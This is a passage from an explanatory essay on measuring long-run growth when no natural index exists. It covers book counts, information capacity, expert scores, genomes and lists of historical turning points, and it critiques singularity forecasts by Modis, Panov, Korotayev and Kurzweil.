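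They also warn that any acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, without improving as fast at tasks that are harder to check. Efficiency would then follow a superexponential curve for a time while most economic uses of AI improved at a more ordinary pace.

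## Writing, print and genomes, where no index was measured

Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and prices all have a true zero, so a doubling means the same thing at any level. Clay tablets, monastery libraries and genomes store information, but nobody at the time measured how much. Anyone who wants to fit a growth equation to their history has to construct a data series first, and how they construct it can determine the shape of the curve.

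### Why scores and rankings have no exponent

Suppose a quantity y follows the growth equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), and somebody else describes the same system by z = y^k, with k above 0. Then

dz/dt = k·y^(k−1)·dy/dt = k·s·y^(k+B)

dz/dt = k·s·z^(1+B/k)

So z follows the same equation, with B/k in place of B and k·s in place of s. The formula for the pole then gives z₀^(−B/k)/(k·s·B/k), which equals y₀^(−B)/(s·B), the same date as before. Such changes of measure are common. For example, engineers can describe a chip by how many transistors fit along one edge or on the whole surface, and the second number is the square of the first.

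Other rescalings distort the results more. The table uses the example hyperbola y = 200/(100 − t), which has B = 1 and a pole at year 100.

| Year | y | y² | √y | 100 − 200/y | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 75 | 8 | 64 | 2.8 | 75 | 3 |
| 87.5 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 87.5 | 4 |
| Value of B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | none |

Every column puts the four dates in the same order, but the fifth rises by exactly one point a year and reaches 100 at the date of the pole, showing nothing unusual there. If we know only which level was higher, we have no reason to prefer one column to another, so we can't determine B.

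A ratio scale removes this freedom, leaving only the unit to choose. Replacing y with c·y changes s to s·c^(−B) but does not change B.

Some findings hold even on a scale without a true zero. Replacing y with z = g(y), where g is any smooth increasing function, changes neither the order of events nor the number of years by which one region trails another. If growth suddenly speeds up without a jump in level, the ratio of the speeds just before and just after also stays the same. This is because dz/dt = g′(y)·dy/dt, and g′(y) is the same at both moments, so it cancels out of the ratio. Such a scale can therefore show that the pace of progress tripled in a certain year, but not whether growth was exponential.

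### Counting manuscripts and printed books

The simplest remedy is to count something physical, as Koh and Magee did for storage and bandwidth. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated the output of books in Western Europe from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, they took a sample of surviving manuscripts and corrected for the places and periods it under-represents. For print, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an estimated number of copies per title.

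The table's counts come from *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (Tentotwo, 2011), a Wikipedia contributor's transcription of the estimates. The last column shows each century's output divided by the number of books produced from the year 500 to the start of that century, including books since lost.

| Century | Books produced (millions) | Change on previous century | Output per book already produced |
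|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.77 | 3.6× | 1.2 |
| 13th | 1.76 | 2.3× | 1.3 |
| 14th | 2.75 | 1.6× | 0.9 |
| 15th | 17.6 | 6.4× | 3.0 |
| 16th | 217 | 12.4× | 9.3 |
| 17th | 532 | 2.4× | 2.2 |
| 18th | 984 | 1.8× | 1.3 |

If books helped to produce more books with a positive scale effect, the last column should rise as the stock grows. It rises while print spreads, then falls back. The stock was about 560 times as large at the start of the eighteenth century as at the start of the thirteenth, but it grew by the same proportion in both centuries.

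AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* fits separate exponentials to output before and after the printing press, and finds that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. That change depends heavily on how the fit treats the first decades of print. In the century totals, output doubles every 52 years counting from the fifteenth century, but only every 92 years counting from the sixteenth. Apart from the two century-to-century steps that include the spread of print, output roughly doubled each century both early and late in the record. The press therefore looks much more like a large one-off gain than a change to permanently faster growth.

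The estimation method changes at the same time as the technology, which weakens this conclusion because a mismatch between the two methods would look like an effect of printing. The early print figures are also very uncertain. According to *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books*, scholars who multiply editions by copies have estimated the fifteenth century's output at anywhere from 8 million to more than 20 million items. The census found documented print runs for just over 250 editions, about 1 per cent of those known to survive. Most were large commissions from churches and governments, so their average of just under 600 copies is probably too high for ordinary books.

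It is also unclear how well a count of books measures knowledge. A thousand copies of one Bible add a thousand to the total. Counting titles would come closer to counting new information, but under the rules quoted in Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*, a new edition of the same Bible is a new title. Book counts also reflect demand, which has its own causes. AI Impacts reports that the numbers of universities and monasteries and the size of towns explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval book output per person. AI Impacts would have preferred a measure such as pages per worker per hour, which depends more directly on technique, but found no such data.

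The existing measures of technique disagree. Our World in Data cites a press in Florence that charged three florins in 1483 for 1,025 copies of a work, when a scribe would have charged one florin a copy, a 341-fold saving. It also cites an English series in which the productivity of book production rose 20-fold over two centuries. The first figure compares what a press and a scribe would charge for one large job, and the second tracks the price of a standard book relative to wages. Both are right, but we could learn little about one from a curve fitted to the other.

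### Counting bits

Researchers can estimate amounts of information directly for recent decades. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, added up the capacity of 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks, for the years 1986 to 2007. The world's storage capacity grew 23 per cent a year, two-way telecommunication 28 per cent, broadcasting 6 per cent and general-purpose computing 58 per cent. The growth rate of information therefore depends on which capacity is measured, even before anyone chooses a curve to fit.

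The unit also matters. *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) counts bits after compression, which removes any part of a file that a machine could predict from the rest. Better compression therefore lets the same disk hold more. In the paper's illustrative figures, a megabyte of disk space filled with video held 1/60 of a compressed megabyte in 1986, 1/3 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007.

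By this measure, an unchanged disk gained 22 per cent a year. The first seven years contributed a factor of 20 to the total of 60. If disk space for video had grown at a steady exponential rate, growth in the amount of stored video would therefore appear to slow. Counting compressed bits instead of disk space can change the shape of the curve as well as its slope.

Because data on compression are scarce, the storage and communication series have only four dates, seven years apart. Hilbert and López regard the three periods between those dates as the minimum for judging the shape of growth. Their computing totals show that three periods can settle little. Capacity rose 31-fold, then 80-fold, then 109-fold, which would give a B of about 0.04. But they also report that specialised chips, such as graphics processors, went from 59 to 97 per cent of the total. The growth rate of a sum of exponentials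 rises as the fastest-growing part takes over, even if each part grows at a constant rate, so at least some of the acceleration comes from adding different kinds of machine together.

Capacity also differs from use. If every internet subscription had run at its promised speed nonstop throughout 2007, the traffic would have been 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Counting only the hours people said they were online gives 0.9 zettabytes, and the actual traffic on the main networks was about 0.07. A constant ratio between these measures would leave B unchanged, but the ratio can shift as people's habits change over decades.

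### Scores from experts

Historians often have nothing to count before the modern period, so they have tried scoring societies instead. In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), Ian Morris scored them on four traits: energy use, city size, military power and information technology. The information technology scores start in 3000 BCE for the West and 1300 BCE for the East. They combine an estimate of how many people could read and write, and how well, with a multiplier for the technology they had.

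If a tenth of a population can read, universal literacy can raise Morris's score at most tenfold. Any further growth has to come from the multiplier, which Morris set by judgement. A hyperbola fitted to the modern part of the series would therefore mostly reflect his judgement of how much better computers are than print.

The Bayesian Investor Blog (2015) makes a related complaint about the combined index. With the simplest scaling, information use and military power hardly matter until about 1900, then rise so fast that they seem likely to far outweigh the other two traits. Even the literacy estimates are doubtful. A review reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando notes that literacy is always troublesome to define, that some modern countries claim a rate of 100 per cent, and that there is no relevant information for most of history.

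Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, reviews the book more favourably. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Measure of Civilization*, Currie calls the work extremely thorough and values it for making readers engage with the assumptions behind any account of past societies. Morris was mainly comparing East and West, and the lack of a ratio scale does less harm there. If both regions are on the same scale, the number of centuries by which one reached a given score before the other doesn't depend on how he spaced the scores, though it does depend on whether he judged the two regions consistently.

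Coders for the Seshat databank, which covers hundreds of past societies, answer narrower questions. They record whether a society had written records and whether it had particular kinds of text, such as calendars or histories. Two historians are more likely to agree on these answers than on a score out of 250. But a society that has every kind of text on the list can't score any higher, however many books it produces. The total therefore levels off at the length of the list, and the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to it would reflect the coders' choice of list.

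### An index built from attributes

A technology with several measurable attributes allows another approach, which Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, used for infantry weapons. They had more than 120 weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles, and no accepted measure of how good each one was. So they multiplied four attributes together, each raised to a power:

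index = constant × V^a₁ × D^a₂ × M^a₃ × R^a₄

V is the projectile's speed as it leaves the weapon, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the rate of fire. For each of five growth laws, they then chose the powers and the growth curve together so that the index would follow the curve as closely as possible.

The last column of the table applies each set of powers to the oldest and newest of their example weapons, a longbow from 1180 and the M27 rifle from 2008.

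| Growth law | Power on rate of fire | R² | BIC | Rise from longbow to M27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 3,000-fold |
| Logarithm rises with time squared | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 38,000-fold |
| Logarithm rises with time cubed | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 1.1 million-fold |
| Double exponential | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 30,000-fold |
| Two exponentials, break in 1832 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 83,000-fold |

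All five growth laws fit well, which is not very surprising, because the method searches for whichever combination of attributes follows the chosen curve. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the growth law. The laws also give estimates of how much better the rifle is than the bow that differ by a factor of more than 300.

Kott and colleagues reject the exponential because it gives the rate of fire almost no weight, although armies tried for centuries to increase it. This is their strongest argument because it relies on knowledge from outside the fit. They then prefer the second curve, which accelerates without a pole, although the curve with a break has a better BIC and R². The second curve had the smallest average error when they fitted the curves to early weapons and forecast later ones. However, two of the three forecasts used only data from before 1800, which contain no information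 about growth after 1832, so the test puts the curve with a break at a disadvantage.

The overall power of the index is also arbitrary. Kott and colleagues set a₁ to 2 so that V and M would enter roughly as they do in kinetic energy, and note that the choice doesn't affect the fit. Setting a₁ to 1 and halving the other powers would replace the index with its square root. The rifle's index would then be about 200 times the longbow's instead of 38,000 times, and B would double in any hyperbola fitted to the index.

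The same method could work for writing. Useful attributes might include how many words one worker can copy in a day, the price of a copy in days' wages, how long a copy lasts and how quickly a reader can find a passage. Our World in Data cites an estimate of about 3,000 words a day for a medieval scribe. The powers should come from a source other than the growth curve, such as what buyers paid for each improvement. Zhu's price index for AI models uses market prices in a similar way.

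### Genomes as a record of information

Genetic information has a natural unit, the base pair, and a true zero. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plot the length of useful DNA in major groups of organisms against the date when each group arose, and find that it doubled about every 376 million years. Extending the trend back to a single base pair puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so they conclude that life began elsewhere.

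Their explanation is a clear case of compounding information. A gene that improves DNA copying helps every other gene survive, including genes that appear later. New genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more raw material for them. Complex organisms also have many kinds of cells in which a new gene might be useful. If each gene adds equally to the chance of gaining another, the number of genes grows exponentially.

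The first difficulty is choosing what to count. Some single-celled organisms have several orders of magnitude more DNA than a human cell, so total length is a poor guide to complexity. Sharov and Gordon count only functional, non-repeating sequences. This is sensible, but each data point then depends on a judgement about which DNA has a function. They leave a correction for the information in non-coding DNA to future work. Another measure of complexity, which they cite, gives an origin of life 5 to 6 billion years ago.

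The second difficulty is that the rate may not have been constant. Some biologists think early evolution was unusually fast because the first organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon reply that it was probably slower, because early life lacked accurate copying and a ready supply of chemical building blocks.

Their figures for simpler organisms are evidence against a constant rate. They give a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria, based on a largest known genome of 13 million base pairs. Growing from one base pair to 13 million takes almost 24 doublings, or about 18 billion years at that rate. For archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, the same calculation gives 24 billion years. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, so the ancestors of both groups must have gained DNA much faster at some point.

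Sharov and Gordon instead take the slower rates as a sign that growth sped up when more complex cells evolved, which would push the origin of life even further back. But the difference also shows how much the trend depends on which lineages are included. A chart that moves from bacteria to mammals is a frontier series: it follows the organisms with the largest useful genomes at each stage, while most lineages stayed far below them. The line may describe the last few billion years fairly well, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating back over more than 5 billion years from which we have no organisms.

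### Fitting a path that nobody observed

When the evidence consists of rough counts, ranges or categories, a model can treat the true size of the system as hidden. Let x(t) be the logarithm of that size. One equation describes how x changes over a short step Δ, and the other how each piece of evidence depends on it:

x(t + Δ) = x(t) + r·Δ + shock

observation = x(t) + error

The growth law sets the growth rate r, which is constant for an exponential, s·e^(B·x) for a hyperbola, and one value before the break and another after it for a two-piece curve. A shock changes all later values, as in Roodman's model of world output, while an error changes only the recorded value. Without the error term, the model would fit a miscount as a sudden spurt followed by a collapse.

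A range of estimates can be converted into a probability distribution for the error. If the estimates of 8 to 20 million printed items in the fifteenth century represent a 90 per cent range, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 12.6 million and the typical error is about 30 per cent. The manuscript counts all rely on similar corrections, so they could all be too low. A model should represent this shared error with one unknown factor that multiplies all the manuscript counts.

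Categories need thresholds. If coders assign a society to category j whenever x plus their error lies between τ_(j−1) and τ_j, then

P(category j) = Φ((τ_j − x)/σ) − Φ((τ_(j−1) − x)/σ)

Here σ is the typical size of a coder's error and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

The thresholds raise the rescaling problem again. Suppose a society enters four successive categories in years 0, 50, 75 and 87.5. If each category represents twice as much recorded information as the last, growth was hyperbolic. If the thresholds are 50, 25 and 12.5 units apart, growth was linear. Fitting the thresholds by computer doesn't help, because either growth pattern can then be made to fit. The thresholds have to come from examples measured on a ratio scale, such as the number of documents that archaeologists find for typical societies in each category.

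The researcher then repeats the fit with several growth laws and several reasonable scalings and keeps only the results that hold in all of them.

| Evidence | Order and time lags | Breaks | Total growth and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks or categories with unknown thresholds | yes | no | no |
| Scores on a smooth scale | yes | date and change of speed | no |
| Quantity on a ratio scale | yes | date and change of speed | yes, for that quantity |

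Smoothness is important because a scorer who raises the technology multiplier in the year of the first telegraph is assuming the break that appears in the scores.

In the book counts, output rose 79-fold between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries and 4.5-fold over the next two centuries. An error in the sixteenth-century figure alone could explain this difference only if that figure were more than four times too high. If the error were only in the manuscript counts, they would have to be about 17 times too low compared with the later counts of printed books. Errors that large are possible but unlikely, so the faster growth in the earlier period is probably real, though the data can't support a precise estimate of how much faster it was.

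### A current index without a true zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index, used earlier to measure how strongly AI speeds up AI research, has the same problem even though its data are recent and plentiful. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

The zero of the index is arbitrary, so the B = −1 implied by a straight line does not show that AI progress is falling further behind an exponential every year. A rise from 150 to 164 points is 9 per cent. Subtracting 100 from every score would make the same rise 28 per cent, without changing any model.

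Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute gives one way to convert the points into a quantity with a true zero. At that rate, gaining 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 8.6 every year, which is exponential growth with B = 0. If the same progress is measured by task length, as in Ord's example, its growth curve might even have a pole.

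The straight line is evidence of steady progress in index points, but whether AI is "accelerating" depends on how much improvement a point represents. The comparison between the two kinds of model depends less on the scale. A gain of 14 points is 2.3 times a gain of 6, and moving the zero or changing the size of a point doesn't alter that ratio. A nonlinear rescaling could still change it once the two groups are at different levels, because a point might represent more improvement at the top of the scale.

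### A procedure for a system without an index

1. Decide what is growing, and whether it is a stock or a flow. For print, the number of books in existence, the number printed each year and the cost of a copy need separate series.
2. Look for a quantity with a true zero before looking at any curves. Note every date when the unit, the sources or the method of counting changes.
3. If several attributes matter, choose their powers from prices, users' choices or engineering knowledge. Fix the overall power too, since doubling every power squares the index.
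4. If there are only scores or categories, use examples with known quantities to set the thresholds. Without such examples, use the data only for order and time lags.
5. Give every observation a range, and give observations that rely on the same assumption a shared error.
6. Fit an exponential, a two-piece exponential, a double exponential and a hyperbola to the earlier data, and compare their forecasts with the later data.
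7. Repeat the fit with other reasonable units and with the index squared and square-rooted. B should change as the rescaling formula predicts. If the preferred growth law changes as well, the data are too weak to choose one.
8. Report the order of events, the dates of any breaks, and upper and lower bounds. Report B only for a ratio scale, and name the quantity it describes.

Sometimes the right decision is not to fit a growth law. Four dates give at most three growth rates, which are too few to test a curve that can bend. The errors may be as large as the growth, or a change of method may coincide with the only break in the series and be large enough to explain it. If somebody chose an index's exponents to make its history smooth, the index isn't evidence that history was smooth. If historians know only when each invention appeared, there is no level y to put into the equation, so a researcher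 can study only the gaps between the dates.

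## Lists of turning points, where only dates are known

Historians can often date a major transition, such as the first farms or the first steam engines, without knowing how much a society produced or knew at the time. If the gaps between transitions keep shrinking by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, so the transitions converge on a date. Forecasters have applied this method to lists that go back to the first stars. But someone has to choose which events to list, and critics suspect that this choice creates the acceleration.

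### Meyer's four dates

Roodman credits François Meyer with perhaps the first such series, published in 1947. Meyer dated the starts of four upswings in human development to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so the first is 2.4 times the second and the second is 2.5 times the third. The average ratio is r = √(3950/650), or 2.47.

If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be 650/r, 650/r² and so on. Their sum is

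650/r + 650/r² + 650/r³ + … = 650/(r − 1) ≈ 440 years

which puts the pole near 2190. The next upswing would come in about 2014, and the two after it in about 2121 and 2164.

With only three gaps, the forecast depends heavily on each date. If Meyer had dated the last upswing to 1700, the same calculation would give a pole in about 2083, and with 1800 it would give about 2309. Meyer's explanation for the acceleration doesn't support the forecast either. It draws on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Roodman calls it pseudoscientific.

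### What the gaps leave out

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If each transition multiplies the system's size by a factor q instead of 2, the gaps shrink by a factor of

r = q^B

The dates give only r. Meyer's ratio of 2.47 fits any of these combinations:

| Scale effect B | Growth per transition, q |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 8,000-fold |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate for world output) | 5.2-fold |
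| 1 | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 1.6-fold |

All four have the same pole. Scores and rankings also have this rescaling problem, but it is most severe here because a list of dates contains no sizes.

The formula also assumes that q is the same every time. If it isn't, shrinking gaps don't show that growth sped up. Under plain exponential growth, a small step takes less time than a large one, so a historian who marks smaller and smaller steps will get shorter and shorter gaps. Something like this may have happened with Meyer's dates. At the average growth rates in the population figures Kremer compiled, the population grew roughly 16-fold over Meyer's first gap, threefold over the second and twofold over the third. For most of that time the growth rate hardly changed. The three steps were therefore far from equal when measured by population, though that isn't the only possible measure of development.

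### Lists that go back billions of years

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to turn the gaps into a measurement. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all major milestones are about equally important. The complexity added by each one is then

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap. Complexity therefore jumps by more when the gaps get shorter, because the definition says so. Modis had no separate measurement of complexity that could have contradicted this.

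He gathered 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and one by the biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the dates into logarithmic time buckets, which are longer further into the past, and chose the buckets so that each contained one cluster of dates. He used the peaks of these clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones. This method partly produces the result, because having one milestone per logarithmic bucket makes the gaps between milestones shrink by a roughly constant factor.

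Modis fitted two curves to the complexity jumps, with milestone number instead of date on the horizontal axis. The first was an exponential, in which each gap between milestones is 2.1 times as long as the next. In calendar time, this curve is a hyperbola with a calculated pole at about 2020. The second curve was the growth rate of an S-curve, and it peaked around 1990. Modis preferred the second on statistical and common-sense grounds, and concluded that change would slow down.

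That preference rests on very little recent data. The last three gaps in the published list are 125, 50 and 45 years, so the final gap is barely shorter than the one before it. Of the other 12 lists, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis considered it distorted by its calendar format, so he mostly chose the recent milestones himself. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, by David LePoire, notes that the same milestone series can be read as half of a logistic curve or as an approach to a singularity.

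Ray Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence for the singularity reading. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had meanwhile compiled a shorter list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The gaps between these revolutions shrink by a factor of 2.67 each time, and he calculated that the pole fell in 2004.

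### Korotayev's refit

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one equation to both lists. He took the reciprocal of each gap as the rate of transitions per year and fitted

rate = C/(t* − t)^β

where t* is the pole and C and β are constants.

| List | Pole t* | C | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | 2029 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
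| Panov | 2027 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |

β means different things in the two lists and in von Foerster's population formula, which also has its pole near 2027. Korotayev found it striking that β was so close to 1 in all three. In the population formula the exponent is 1/B, so a value near 1 reflects how growth depends on size. If the gaps in a list of dates shrink by a constant factor, each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left. The rate is then proportional to 1/(t* − t), and β is exactly 1 whatever the value of B. The gaps in both lists shrink steadily, so β was almost bound to be close to 1.

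The R² values are also less impressive than they look. The time left ranges over about eight orders of magnitude, and the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, so only old events can be followed by long gaps. If 27 events fell at random along a logarithmic scale of age, the same regression would typically have an R² of about 0.97. Modis's milestones are more evenly spaced than that, as one would expect from his buckets. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) makes a related objection to Kurzweil's use of correlations, which is that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, but neither describes the other well.

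The agreement on the date is partly luck. Moving the pole by 30 years makes almost no difference to its distance from an event a million years ago, so the estimate depends on the last few gaps between turning points. A rough calculation suggests that Modis's dates are compatible with any pole between about 2005 and 2050. Two methods applied to the same transitions from Panov's list gave poles in 2004 and 2027.

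Korotayev also discusses Alexey Fomin's calculation that world population grew by an average factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between Panov's transitions in the human era. The gaps between transitions shrank by about the same factor, so B in the formula r = q^B is about 1. However, if population follows von Foerster's hyperbola, the two factors will match for any list that converges on the same pole, even a list of arbitrary events. The match therefore doesn't show that the transitions caused the growth.

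Despite the close fits, Korotayev doesn't expect a sudden technological explosion. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the pole, and he thinks the pace of transitions has probably begun to slow in the same way. He reads the pole as a rough sign of an inflection point. That is more plausible than an infinite number of transitions by 2029, but it is based on the population record and research on slowing economic growth, not on the fitted equation, which has no inflection point.

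### Recent events in finer detail

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber matched major developments of the past 40,000 years to a scale that ends in 2040, with each interval half as long as the one before. As an objection to his own forecast, he suggested that people and history books may simply give equal space to each doubling of the distance into the past. Most people, for example, can name more important events from the past century than from any century of the Bronze Age. He also admitted that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the final date.

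To see how this habit affects the method, suppose notable events have always happened at a steady rate of one every ten years, with no acceleration. Two historians, one writing in 1500 and the other in 2000, each choose the events closest to 8,100, 2,700, 900, 300 and 100 years before their own time.

| | Written in 1500 | Written in 2000 | Gap before this event (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 6600 BCE | 6100 BCE | – |
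| Second | 1200 BCE | 700 BCE | 5,400 |
| Third | 600 CE | 1100 CE | 1,800 |
| Fourth | 1200 | 1700 | 600 |
| Fifth | 1400 | 1900 | 200 |
| Pole | 1500 | 2000 | |

Each gap is exactly a third of the one before, so the remaining time is 200/(3 − 1), or 100 years, and each list converges on the year its author wrote it. Both lists would give a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 making a similar list from printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The next intervals would be 12, 6 and 3 years, so history should have converged around 1540.

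Kurzweil's critics noticed the problem soon after his book came out. Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) extended his line of key events to the present and asked why the singularity was still 40 years away. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, by Kevin Kelly, argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and found the singularity arriving then. This objection works against charts that measure time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, with events chosen by somebody living at the end of the period. Kelly goes too far when he applies it to exponential growth in general, because a chart of training compute by calendar year has no pole and has the same slope whoever draws it.

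In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension invalid because the time axis is logarithmic, and said the charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. He is right that a scale of "years ago" cannot show future dates. Korotayev's refit avoids this problem by measuring time to an estimated pole. But neither Kurzweil's reply nor Korotayev's refit answers the more serious objection that the historians in the table would find acceleration even where there was none.

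### Two lists with no source in common

Defenders' best reply is that independent compilers get the same curve. Korotayev reports that Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and that neither knew of the other's project. Their reference lists share no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 are Russian works and nine are Russian translations. Korotayev distrusted many of the descriptions and dates on both lists, and began to take the lists seriously only when he found that one equation fitted both.

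This makes copying an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make the lists independent evidence. Both authors wrote in the early 2000s, so a tendency to remember recent centuries in more detail would pull both poles towards the same date. Different books can also draw on the same knowledge. Geologists in Russia and America divide the past at the same mass extinctions, and both lists include the Cambrian explosion, the start of farming and the thinkers of the first millennium BCE. Older rocks and settlements are also less likely to survive, which leaves everybody with less evidence of the distant past.

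The differences between the lists are harder to explain if history had a fixed series of major transitions. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list, and only one has nearly the same name and date in both. Between about 240 million and 200,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones, including the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov has seven, most of them different. Modis and Panov chose different events but got the same spacing, possibly because of how they chose them.

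Defenders could answer that important events of all sizes became more frequent, so any reasonable sample would show the increase. That is possible, and the population record does show faster growth after 1700. But testing it would require counting every event above a fixed level of importance, and neither list does that.

### How to separate acceleration from recall

One way to reduce recall bias in these lists is to fix the selection rule before anyone looks at the dates. Specialists in each period could list every change at least as important as an agreed example, such as the spread of printing. Each group would get the same amount of time and the same number of pages. If the Bronze Age specialists found as many changes per century as the specialists in modern history, the acceleration would be an effect of recall. The specialists would still find it difficult to judge whether bronze casting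 mattered as much as printing, but they would not be choosing events to fill out a timeline.

Comparing lists written at different times would also help test whether the acceleration is real. If it is, the pole should stay at roughly the same date, but if it comes only from authors recalling recent events better, the pole should move forward in time with the date of the list. Successive editions of one encyclopaedia would be a good source, since their authors could not have known what happened later. The existing lists allow only a weak version of this test.

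| List | Compiled | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer | 1947 | about 2190 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, cited by Korotayev | 2001 | 1981 |
| Modis, exponential fit | 2002 | about 2020 |
| Panov's own calculation | 2003–05 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 |

The four modern poles all fall within 35 years of their lists' publication, as recall would predict. But those lists were published within about five years of each other, so a real pole in the early twenty-first century would produce much the same pattern. Meyer's list is the only early one. Its pole falls more than two centuries after he wrote and more than a century after the modern poles, which fits neither explanation well, though with four dates this may be noise.

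An older forecast seems to give the defenders better support. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 and by 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. That is close to Korotayev's dates, and Adams made the forecast more than a century ahead. However, he started from the doubling of coal extraction, and steady doubling never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the date came from his further assumptions about human thought. The forecast is also imprecise, because it allows any date up to 2025.

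Researchers can also fit only the dates up to an earlier year and check whether later transitions occur when the fit predicts. This test alone can't detect the effect of recall. If researchers drop the event of 1900 from the list of the historian writing in 2000, the remaining dates still converge on 2000, because the historian chose them looking back from that year. The test does show how much an estimate can depend on a single gap. Leaving the last gap, a slow one, out of Modis's list moves the best-fitting pole from Korotayev's 2029 back to roughly 2005, by the same rough calculation as before.

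A forecast published before the events is a fairer test, because its author cannot choose the events with hindsight. Modis's later *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* checks the predictions from 2002. The exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, each as important as the earlier ones, but Modis saw none. The S-curve predicted the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

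The result counts against the exponential, but Modis favoured the S-curve and judged the outcome himself. A supporter of the exponential could nominate the smartphone as the 2008 milestone. Modis has also changed his own classification. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a new list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and counts AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the internet. If so, AI arrived years before the date given by the earlier S-curve. The new curve puts the next milestone around 2050–2052, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again concludes that the rise in novelty may soon slow.

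Nobody wrote down in 2002 what would count as a milestone, so the missed dates are inconclusive. For the 2050 date to be a real test, forecasters need to publish a definition now, with examples of near misses, and let the events be judged by people who don't know what each curve predicted.
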